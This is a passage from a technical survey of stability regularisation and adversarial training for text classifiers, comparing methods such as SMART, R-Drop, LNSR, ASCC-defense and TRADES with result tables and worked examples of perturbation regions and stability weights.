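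In practice the gap between the two kinds of training is much smaller, partly because researchers tune the perturbation size separately for each method. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues report an error rate of 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with virtual adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the rates were 6.67%, 6.30% and 5.81%. Random perturbations brought roughly half of the improvement with less computation per step. These error rates are for clean images, so they don't show how well either method would resist an attack.

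### Moving the idea to text

One can add a small number to a pixel but not to a word, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word vectors instead. The network could then make any perturbation of fixed size insignificant by learning much longer word vectors. To prevent this, they rescaled the vectors to a standard mean and variance.

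On IMDB, virtual adversarial training lowered the error on clean reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, while random perturbations lowered it to 6.78%. Both methods also used 50,000 unlabeled reviews, so the perturbations alone do not account for all of the improvement over ordinary training.

Training also changed which words had similar vectors. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words appear in similar sentences. After virtual adversarial training, it was the 21st. The stability term can thus push apart words that the classifier needs to distinguish, because a small movement from "good" should no longer reach "bad". This helps a sentiment classifier, but it doesn't ensure that synonyms end up close together.

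The method did worse on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film review excerpts, where the error rose from 17.9% to 19.1%. The experiment used fewer than 10,000 labelled training excerpts, averaging 20 words, and almost 8 million unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the stability term on the unlabelled text outweighed the clean loss, so the network learned to make stable but less accurate predictions. Combining virtual adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training, which uses the true labels, reduced the error to 16.6%.

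Their aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and they also state that the method is not meant as a defence. A perturbed vector usually doesn't correspond to an actual word, and an attacker who can only submit text can't access the vectors.

### Misspellings and word substitutions

In *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to stop attacks that use misspellings rather than synonyms. Changing "never" to "enver" can make a classifier with a fixed vocabulary label a negative review as positive, because it treats "enver" as an unknown word. Their classifier builds each word's vector from its letters, so a misspelled word still carries some information. During training, they perturb every word by swapping two adjacent letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one.

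Their loss has three parts: the clean loss, the ordinary loss with the true label on the misspelled text, and a stability term. The stability term is the mean squared difference between the vectors of the original and misspelled words, whereas the other methods here compare predictions. This makes sense for spelling, since "enver" should mean exactly what "never" does. With synonyms, the same penalty could pull the vectors of whole chains of words together, which is the problem Jia and colleagues had when they grouped words.

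Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on AG News. The attack targeted the most influential words first and could make up to 30 letter edits per text, counted as edit distance:

| Training of the letter-based classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss only | 91.96% | 70.99% |
| With stability term | 91.70% | 76.04% |
| With labelled misspellings | 91.88% | 84.44% |
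| With both | 92.24% | 84.34% |

On its own, the stability term added about 5 points under attack, while training on misspelled text with the true label added more than 13. Once the loss included the labelled misspellings, the stability term brought no further gain against this attack. The letter-based vectors also accounted for much of the full method's performance, since a similar classifier with a fixed vocabulary reached only 53.41%. The full method's good results are therefore weak evidence for the stability term, and they don't show how well a penalty on predictions would have worked.

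Yi, Yu and colleagues (2022) addressed attacks on whole words in *Fine-tuning more stable neural text classifiers for defending word level adversarial attacks*, published in *Applied Intelligence*. The objective at the start of this section covers a broader family of methods, in which the distance, the perturbation and the stability weight can all vary.

### SMART

SMART, the fine-tuning method of Jiang and colleagues, applies the idea to large pre-trained language models. Such models have hundreds of millions of weights, and a task may have only a few thousand labelled examples, so fine-tuning can easily overfit. SMART adds two penalties to the clean loss:

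total loss = clean loss + λ · (worst symmetrised KL near the clean text) + μ · (symmetrised KL from an earlier model)

The first penalty, the stability term, lets each number in the word vectors change by at most 10⁻⁵ and searches for the allowed change that moves the prediction furthest. Jiang and colleagues used a λ of 1, 3 or 5.

The search starts by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the word vectors. It computes the gradient of the symmetrised KL there and rescales it so that its largest entry is 1. It then takes one step of size 10⁻³ along the gradient and cuts any change larger than 10⁻⁵ back to that limit. Because the step size is 100 times the limit, most entries whose gradient is more than a few hundredths of the largest end up exactly at the limit, so in effect the search uses only the sign of the gradient for these entries.

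Perturbations this small usually produce a very small penalty. In a text of 100 words or word fragments, each with a vector of 768 numbers, changing every number by 10⁻⁵ moves the whole input a distance of about 0.003. The Lipschitz bound in the previous section implies that the symmetrised KL can reach 0.01 only if the logits move at least 50 times as far as the input. The penalty therefore matters mainly where the network's output changes very steeply. It has little direct influence on moderate slopes that could still produce a large shift over the distance between two synonyms.

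The second penalty, called the proximal term, keeps the model's predictions on clean text close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights. The average keeps 99% of its previous value at each update during the first tenth of training and 99.9% after that, so the copy follows the current model slowly. Jiang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, μ, to 1. The comparison requires one more forward pass per step, but no backward pass through the averaged model.

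Software that implements SMART can differ significantly from the published algorithm. *smart pytorch*, an independent implementation (Schneider, 2022), doesn't limit the perturbation to 10⁻⁵. It rescales the noise so that the largest entry in each word's vector is close to 1, about 100,000 times the paper's limit. It also leaves the gradient at its natural size, which is tiny so close to the clean text. Unless the network is extremely steep, the search step barely changes the direction of the random starting noise. The result is closer to training with large random noise than to a worst-case search in a tiny neighbourhood. The example code uses a stability weight of 0.02 and sums the final divergence over the batch instead of averaging it. A value of λ from the paper therefore can't be used directly in this code.

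### What SMART's experiments measured

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART mainly on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and removed each penalty in turn to measure its effect. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in QNLI, whether a passage answers a question; in SST, whether a sentence from a film review is favourable; and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same. The results below are for the smaller version of BERT. The MRPC row gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

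| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | SMART without stability term | SMART without proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

On MNLI, removing the stability term lowers accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, which erases most of SMART's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, SMART gains 7.7 points, but removing the stability term only lowers accuracy from 71.2% to 70.8%, a difference of one example in the 277-example development set. Removing the proximal term instead doesn't change RTE accuracy. Either penalty alone seems to prevent most of the overfitting on this small task, so the large gain on RTE is not evidence that stability under perturbed input caused it.

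SST is the closest of these tasks to the review classifiers in this field, and every variant scores within 0.1 points of ordinary fine-tuning on it. A stability term could still improve accuracy under attack without changing clean accuracy, but the GLUE results can't show whether SMART does this, because all the test texts are clean.

Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on MNLI examples that five people had labelled independently. SMART gave RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, larger improvements on examples where the labellers disagreed more. It also brought the model's predicted probabilities closer to the distribution of the human labels. A smoother classifier may thus give probabilities that better reflect the ambiguity of a sentence, a benefit separate from resistance to attacks.

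The SMART paper tested robustness on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. After training on ANLI alone, the large version of RoBERTa scored 51.9% on the test set with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. With extra training data from three other collections, the scores were 53.7% and 57.1%. In that second comparison, SMART lowered accuracy on the first of ANLI's three rounds of examples from 73.8% to 72.4%, but raised it on the third from 44.4% to 50.3%.

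ANLI measures how well a model handles difficult new examples, which may require reasoning it hasn't learned. It doesn't test word substitutions, so a model could score higher on ANLI by learning more about language and still change its prediction when "movie" replaces "film".

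## Choosing the perturbations used in training

The stability term compares the network's predictions for a clean text and a perturbed one, so the network mainly learns to be stable under the kind of perturbation used in training. SMART's perturbations are far smaller than any change of word, and Liu and colleagues use misspellings rather than synonyms. The table compares the main options. K is the number of steps in a search for the most damaging perturbation, and the last column gives the number of backward passes beyond the one used in ordinary training.

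| Perturbation | Real substitutes it can reach | Extra backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes with different dropout | None | 1 |
| Random noise on word vectors or hidden layers | Practically none | 1 |
| Random synonym swaps | All, but few combinations per text | 1 |
| Worst case in a ball around each word vector | None to all, depending on the radius | K + 1 |
| Worst case in the smallest box holding all substitutes | All, along with much else | K + 1 (or a calculation of bounds instead) |
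| Worst case in the convex hull of the substitutes | All, with little else | K + 1 |

### Dropout, noise and random swaps

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the internal units on each pass, so two passes over the same text give slightly different predictions. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu et al., 2021) penalises this difference with the average of the forward and reverse KL, and applies the ordinary loss to both predictions. Each text goes into the batch twice, so a step takes about as much computation as one with a batch twice the size.

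R-Drop raised the smaller BERT's average score on the eight GLUE tasks from 82.9 to 84.1, and its accuracy on SST, the film review task, from 92.4% to 93.0%. But R-Drop never changes the words, so it doesn't train the network directly on synonyms. As with SMART, gains on GLUE don't show that the network resists substitutions.

Layer-wise noise stability regularisation (LNSR) adds random noise to the vectors that enter one layer, usually the first. In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that noise added to BERT's lower layers shrinks over the next few layers but can grow again in the upper ones. Their penalty is the squared distance between the clean and noisy hidden vectors, summed over the layer where the noise enters and every layer above it. Unlike a penalty on predictions, it also penalises changes in these vectors that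 leave the class probabilities unchanged.

For small noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change in a layer's output is about

σ² ‖J‖²

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. LNSR thus penalises how steep the network is on average over all directions, whereas an attacker looks for the steepest one. One can also penalise the Jacobian directly, without adding noise. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such regularisation as usually cheaper than adversarial training, but possibly less effective against targeted attacks.

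Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT with 25 random seeds per task and measured accuracy without any attack. On RTE, average accuracy was 70.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 72.2% with SMART and 73.3% with LNSR. Adding the same kind of noise without penalizing differences between the clean and noisy outputs gave only 70.6%, and across four tasks it helped slightly on two and not at all on the others. LNSR's improvement therefore comes from comparing the two outputs, not from the noise itself.

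Ordinary noise rarely points towards another word. In *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore restrict the noise to the directions from a word to its ten nearest neighbours. In the larger BERT, each word vector has 1,024 numbers, so only about 1% of the squared length of ordinary noise lies in those ten directions. However, the neighbours don't come from a list of synonyms, so if "bad" is among the nearest neighbours of "good", the noise can point from "good" towards "bad".

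The 2022 paper also compares how much computation each kind of noise requires. For a text of ten word fragments and a ten-layer network, its formulas give about 10 operations per vector entry for ordinary noise, 1,000 for noise towards neighbours and 10,000 for a ten-step search for the worst case. Hua and colleagues argue that the worst case is a direction that rarely occurs in real data, and that training on it harms clean accuracy. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary use, but an attacker searches for exactly those rare directions.

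Random synonym swaps produce only texts that an attacker could submit, but there are too many combinations for random sampling to cover. Suppose an attack works only if five particular words each take one particular option out of six. A uniformly random rewording has a 1 in 7,776 chance of containing that combination, so a training run that shows each text ten times will almost certainly miss it.

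Dong and colleagues compared random swaps with their own method, ASCC-defense, which searches for harmful combinations of swaps. Under the Genetic attack on IMDB, the network trained with random swaps scored 46.0 points lower. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same task as MNLI and RTE, the difference was only 7.8 points. SNLI sentences are much shorter than film reviews, so there are fewer combinations for random swaps to miss.

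Wang and Wang (2020) got a better result with random swaps in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and replaced a random selection of words each time it saw a review. Its accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack was 82.2%, compared with 26.3% after ordinary training, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 87.0%. But their classifier also swaps words at random when it is in use. This can undo some of the attacker's substitutions and adds noise to the outputs that guide the attacker's search, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training alone helped.

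### One word and three substitutes

The three search regions in the table are easiest to compare in two dimensions. Suppose each word vector had only two numbers, with "film" at (0, 0) and its substitutes "movie" at (2, 1), "picture" at (1, 2) and "flick" at (4, 3).

A ball around "film" must have a radius of 5 to reach "flick". In two dimensions, this ball is a disc with an area of about 79, and three quarters of it lies to the left of or below "film", where there are no substitutes.

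The smallest box with sides parallel to the axes runs from (0, 0) to (4, 3) and has an area of 12. It fits better because it extends only towards the substitutes. However, it still includes the corner (4, 0), which combines the first number of "flick" with the second number of "film" and doesn't correspond to any word.

The convex hull of the four word vectors is the smallest convex region that contains them, shaped like a rubber band stretched around the four points. Its area is 3.5, and every point in it is a weighted average of the four vectors. Points between the words, such as (1.5, 1.5), which is halfway from "movie" to "picture", still don't correspond to words.

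Dong and colleagues measured the same proportions for real words after reducing GloVe word vectors to two dimensions. On average, the hull had 29.2% of the area of the box and 8.4% of the area of the ball. The difference is far greater in the original space. The hull of a word and its eight substitutes has at most eight dimensions, whereas the box can extend in all 300 dimensions of the GloVe vectors. Such a box has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) corners, at most nine of which are words.

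A loose region can make training harder because the network has to keep its prediction stable for inputs that no text can produce. The box remains popular because one can calculate bounds on the network's output for the whole box at once, which can provide a certificate. Training with these bounds can be slow. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report that one pass through the IMDB training set with this method took 4 minutes 53 seconds for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, but 5 seconds for a convolutional network.

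### How large the ball has to be

In the example, the nearest substitutes are 2.24 away from "film". A ball of radius 2 around "film" therefore contains no other word, and the worst point in it doesn't correspond to any text.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow rescaled their word vectors so that each entry had a variance of 1. At that scale, a 300-dimensional vector has a typical length of about 17. Even two words with a high cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 11 apart, so a ball of radius 1 around one of them covers less than a tenth of the distance to the other.

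As with SMART, training the network to be smooth inside such a ball may also make it smooth at real substitutes, but its output can still change sharply just outside the ball.

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) varied the radius in two adversarial training methods, PGD and FreeLB. Both methods search for the worst perturbation within a ball of that radius, but train on it with the true label instead of a stability term. The classifier was BERT, apparently trained on AG News, and its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 19.1% with ordinary training.

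| Radius of the ball | PGD, accuracy under TextFooler | FreeLB, accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| No limit | 45.2% | 45.8% |

With PGD, the smallest ball gave almost no protection, while a ball ten times as large more than doubled the accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5%. The last two rows are identical because the search takes a fixed number of fixed-length steps and never reaches a radius of 1. A larger ball didn't always help, though. Under BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT's suggestions, FreeLB scored 43.6% with the smallest ball and 42.5% with the largest.

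Without a limit on the radius, the number of search steps determines how far the perturbation can go. Accuracy under attack was highest at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, and fell with longer searches. Li and colleagues suggest that perturbed inputs eventually become too unlike the original text to be useful for training.

Larger perturbations also have some theoretical support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error of a simplified language model under attacks on its actual input. The bound falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows. The error itself may not fall with the bound, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

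### How ASCC-defense searches the hull

Dong and colleagues developed ASCC-defense (adversarial sparse convex combination) to train on the worst case in the convex hull. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) had already mixed a word's vector with those of its synonyms. ASCC adds a penalty that keeps the mixture close to a single real word.

A search in the hull has to stay inside it, and the hull changes shape whenever training updates the word vectors. ASCC avoids having to calculate its boundary. For a word with T options, including the word itself, it gives each option an unrestricted number u and converts these numbers to weights w₁ to w_T with softmax. The perturbed vector is then the weighted average of the options' vectors:

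w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the result is in the hull for any values of u. The search can therefore follow the gradient freely, and it does this for all the words in a text at the same time.

Without a further restriction, the search can end at a mixture that doesn't correspond to any word. In the two-dimensional example, equal weights of 0.25 give the point (1.75, 1.5). ASCC discourages such mixtures by penalising the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_j ln w_j. With four options, the entropy ranges from zero, when one option has all the weight, to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when the weights are equal. If "movie" has a weight of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the point is (1.99, 1.02), almost exactly at "movie".

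In real networks, the logits do not change linearly with the word vectors, so the worst point in the hull can lie between words. If the logits were linear, the penalty would be unnecessary, because the forward KL would be convex in the vectors and would reach its maximum over the hull at a corner, which is a real word.

The search maximises

4 · KL(p ‖ q) − 10 · (average entropy per word)

for ten steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 10. That is an unusually high rate. If all the values of u start out equal, the first step moves each of them up or down by about 10. The exponential turns that difference into a ratio of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. After one step, nearly all the weight is therefore on options that the gradient favours, and the remaining steps choose among them.

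The training program then updates the network to lower the total loss from the previous section, using the forward KL and a stability weight of 4. In the running example, the total is 0.11 + 4 × 0.226 = 1.01, about 90% of which comes from the stability term. The entropy penalty affects only the search, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. Each step takes twelve backward passes, ten of them for the search. On a graphics card from 2016, training on IMDB took about 1.5 hours for a convolutional network and 2 hours for an LSTM.

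Because ASCC-defense replaces the vector for "film" with a mixture of word vectors, the gradient also updates the vectors for "movie", "picture" and "flick" in proportion to their weights, whereas adding a small vector to "film" would update only the vector for "film". Training can therefore rearrange a whole group of substitutes without giving them all the same vector.

### Results of ASCC-defense

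Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Gradient-chosen swaps" are real substitutes chosen during training by using the gradient to estimate which would do the most damage. The ball results are for the best radius between 0.1 and 1.

| Training | LSTM, clean | LSTM, Genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, clean | CNN, Genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
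| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| ASCC-defense | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

ASCC-defense has the highest accuracy under both attacks for both networks. An LSTM trained with it had 79.0% accuracy under the Genetic attack, compared with 1.0% after ordinary training, but its clean accuracy was 6 points lower. When the Genetic attack ran without the language model that filters its substitutes, the LSTM still had 76.7% accuracy.

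These results show little about the value of the KL stability term, because Dong and colleagues added it to all the adversarial training methods they compared, including the ball. The ball and the hull differ mainly in their perturbation sets, and the LSTM's accuracy under the Genetic attack differs by 59 points between them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the ball and the box worked best with frozen word vectors, whereas ASCC-defense trained its vectors.

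Most of the protection on IMDB may come from where training places the substitutes' word vectors, and less from how the later layers process them. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from an LSTM trained with ASCC-defense, froze them and trained a new LSTM on top with no stability term or perturbations. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the Genetic attack, while the same procedure with GloVe vectors gave 7.9%. Clean accuracy was 84.1% with the ASCC-defense vectors and 88.5% with GloVe. The ASCC-defense vectors also protected a convolutional network, which kept 71.9% accuracy, compared with 8.6% for GloVe.

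On SNLI, the hull had little advantage over the box. For a simple network that adds up the word vectors, accuracy under the Genetic attack was 76.3% with the hull (ASCC-defense) and 75.0% with the box, while clean accuracy was 77.2% with the hull and 79.4% with the box. A second network's accuracy under attack was similarly close, at 74.5% with the hull and 73.7% with the box. Dong and colleagues had expected the box to suit shallow networks, because the unnecessary space it covers can grow with each layer.

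They also varied the weight of the entropy penalty. For the convolutional network on IMDB, this gave the following accuracies:

| Weight of the entropy penalty | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 10 added 14 points of accuracy under PWWS but only 3 under the Genetic attack. Training on impossible mixtures therefore gave substantial protection, although training near real words gave more. Dong and colleagues suggest that at a weight of 15 the search concentrates too much on single words and no longer finds strong perturbations. The results under the Genetic attack and on clean text fit this explanation, but accuracy under PWWS was highest at 15. On SNLI, raising the weight from 0 to 10 added less, 2.9 points under the Genetic attack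 and 1.4 under PWWS.

BERT lost much more clean accuracy in gaining robustness. On IMDB, ASCC-defense raised its accuracy under the Genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. With the same method, the much simpler LSTM reached 79.0% under attack and 82.5% on clean text, so fine-tuning a large pre-trained model lost its usual advantage.

### Later tests

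These results date from 2021, and ASCC-defense is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. Bouri and Saoud report that on IMDB a BiLSTM with ASCC-defense had 84.3% clean accuracy and 76.8% accuracy under the Genetic attack, close to the original results. Their method, which penalises bounds on the network's derivatives and needs no perturbed texts, reached 89.6% clean accuracy and 77.8% under attack.

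*S-GBT* repeats these figures for ASCC-defense and reports 88.4% clean accuracy and 85.6% accuracy under attack for its own method. The 85.6% is measured only on texts that the classifier got right before the attack. As a share of all texts, it would be about 76%, no better than the 76.8% for ASCC-defense if that figure counts all texts. Neither paper tests ASCC-defense on a model newer than BERT.

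The benchmark of Li and colleagues is a harder test because the attacker and the defender used different synonym lists, built from counter-fitted vectors and plain GloVe vectors respectively. On IMDB, BERT with ASCC-defense had only 19.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% after ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 87.8%, so this version lost less clean accuracy than the original, which may also have made it less robust.

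In the benchmark's AG News tests, ASCC-defense kept 39.0% accuracy under TextFooler when it trained on the attacker's substitution list and 28.2% when it trained on its own. Part of that difference may reflect the quality of the lists. Neighbours in plain GloVe vectors include antonyms, so a hull built from them can contain words that should change the prediction.

A ball doesn't depend on a list of substitutes. FreeLB without a limit on the radius kept 45.3% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, more than twice that of ASCC-defense, and its clean accuracy was 93.2%. It also trained on the true label rather than a stability term, so the two methods differ in more than the shape of the region. Still, the hull's precise fit is an advantage only if its list resembles the attacker's. A defender who can't predict which words an attacker will use has a reason to prefer a large ball, even though most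 of it contains no words.

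## Weighing stability against accuracy on unaltered text

The perturbations used in training determine which changes a classifier learns to ignore. The stability weight λ determines how much clean accuracy training will give up to achieve this. Suppose training could choose among three invented two-class classifiers, and consider the probability that each gives to the true class of one text:

| Classifier | Clean text | Perturbed text | Clean loss | Forward KL | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 20 |
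|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.698 | 0.121 | 0.749 | 14.0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.226 | 0.249 | 0.738 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A is very confident on the clean text but wrong after the perturbation. B is less confident but right both times, and C has learned nothing. B's total falls below A's once λ exceeds (0.223 − 0.051) / (0.698 − 0.026), or about 0.26, and C's total falls below B's once λ exceeds about 18. B, the most useful classifier, therefore has the lowest total over the wide range of λ between these two values.

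### Splitting the errors under attack

The theory behind TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) set out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a way of counting errors. The robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation, including no change at all. Each of these inputs is either wrong to begin with, or right to begin with but open to a perturbation that flips the prediction. No input belongs to both groups, so

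robust error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of inputs in the second group.

For BERT on IMDB, ordinary fine-tuning gave a clean error of 7.8% and a boundary error of at least 75.8%. ASCC-defense gave a clean error of 22.5% and a boundary error of at least 7.3%. The Genetic attack found far fewer flips with ASCC-defense, and most of the measured errors were on clean text.

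### From the boundary error to a divergence

Training can't minimise the boundary error directly, because a count of flips doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth upper bound. With two classes, let f(x) be a score that is positive when the classifier predicts the first class, such as the first class's logit minus the second's. A perturbation that turns x into x′ flips the prediction when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so that their product is negative. A suitable loss function φ, such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + exp(−a)), is at least 1 when this product is negative and never below 0, so the total loss is at least the number of flips.

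Their theorem is

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(L − L*) + average of max φ(f(x) f(x′) / c)

Here R* is the lowest clean error any classifier could achieve, L is the classifier's average loss φ on clean inputs, and L* is the lowest possible value of L. The function ψ depends on φ and converts excess loss into excess error. The maximum is over all allowed perturbations, and c can be any positive number.

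The theorem requires φ to be non-negative, at least 1 at zero, and "classification-calibrated". The last condition means that predicting the less probable class always gives an expected loss above the lowest achievable. The theorem makes no assumptions about the network or the data distribution.

The proof bounds each part of the split separately. For calibrated losses, a known result limits the excess clean error to ψ⁻¹(L − L*). The boundary error can't exceed the share of inputs whose predictions some perturbation can flip, whether or not those predictions were right, and φ is at least 1 for each of these flips.

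In the film review example, the first swap reduces the logit gap from 2.2 to 0.4. With c = 1, the product of the two gaps is 0.88 and φ is 0.50, even though the label stays the same. A second swap with the same effect would reduce the gap to −1.4 and raise φ to 4.5 for a single flip. Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form holds for every distribution, but the bound can be loose on ordinary data. They tested it on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s, and the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. But the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

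The theorem also doesn't cover the loss that people use in practice. For more than two classes, TRADES replaces φ with a divergence between the two predictions and drops ψ⁻¹. The released code uses the forward KL, as Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) note in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. KL doesn't bound the number of label flips. When a prediction goes from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52), the label changes but the KL is only 0.003, whereas φ is just above 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that approximating a divergence leaves TRADES uncalibrated.

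The difference also affects classifier C. Its logit gap is always zero, so φ is 1 for both its clean loss and its stability term. B has lower values for both, so C cannot beat B under the theorem's penalty at any weight. Under the KL penalty, however, C is perfectly stable because its output is the same for the original and altered text.

### What different weights do

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten weights and attacked them with PGD, which repeatedly follows the gradient towards a more damaging perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the weights. The paper divides the stability term by its λ, so the weights in the table are the paper's 1/λ.

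| λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 99.4 | 93.2 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 95.7 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6.0. Boundary error fell by about 11 points over that second range, but new clean errors offset almost half of that gain. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because recognising digits is easier.

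*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) describes a similar pattern for speech translation models trained on adversarial text. As the KL weight rose from 1 to 10, performance on the original test set declined, and robustness stopped improving at a weight of around 8.

### The weight and the size of the perturbation

Whether a given λ is too large depends on the size of the perturbation. If a larger perturbation lowers B's probability for the true class to 0.60 instead of 0.70, B is still right, but its KL rises from 0.026 to 0.092, and C beats it once λ exceeds about 5 instead of 18. The default weight of 6 in TRADES would then favour C, the useless classifier, which it would not do with the smaller perturbation.

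For small perturbations, KL grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance has about the same effect as multiplying λ by four. But even a very large λ may not help if the training ball is too small to reach any synonym.

A larger weight also can't be relied on to make up for harmless perturbations. Zhang and colleagues tested Zheng and colleagues' stability training, which uses random noise, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy remained high at 94.6%, but accuracy was only 0.15% under PGD, which searches for perturbations that cause errors.

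Another way to shift the balance is to train on clean inputs more often. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains image classifiers on a random mixture of perturbation sizes, including zero. Doubling the relative weight of zero raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% in a small network and from 94.2% to 94.6% in a large one. Under the largest perturbation, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 44.9% in the small network but fell from 48.3% to 46.6% in the large one. The best weight may therefore differ between networks.

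### Choosing λ

The usual way to choose λ is to train the classifier with several values and compare the results on held-out validation texts. The total loss is not comparable across values of λ, because λ changes its scale. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable, but they are usually highest at different values of λ.

One way to combine them is to estimate how often attacks will occur. If attackers alter a share a of the incoming texts, the expected accuracy is

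(1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · accuracy under attack

By this measure, the CIFAR-10 classifier with a λ of 5 is better than the one with a λ of 1 only if attackers alter more than 47% of the inputs. The one with a λ of 1 is better than the one with a λ of 0.1 if they alter more than 19%. The formula weights all errors equally, which is often wrong. A spam filter's owner may care more about a successful attack than about an ordinary mistake, or the reverse.

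Researchers often select for accuracy under attack alone. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses TRADES with a weight of 5 and bases early stopping on adversarial validation images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fixes the weight at 1, on the grounds that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage over adversarial training, which has no such weight. This removes one source of bias but may understate what TRADES can do, since accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 kept rising as the weight increased well beyond 1.

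Tuning against a single attack can lead to the wrong weight. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of a larger CIFAR-10 classifier under several attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Accuracy, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| DeepFool | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| L-BFGS | 84.4% | 81.6% |

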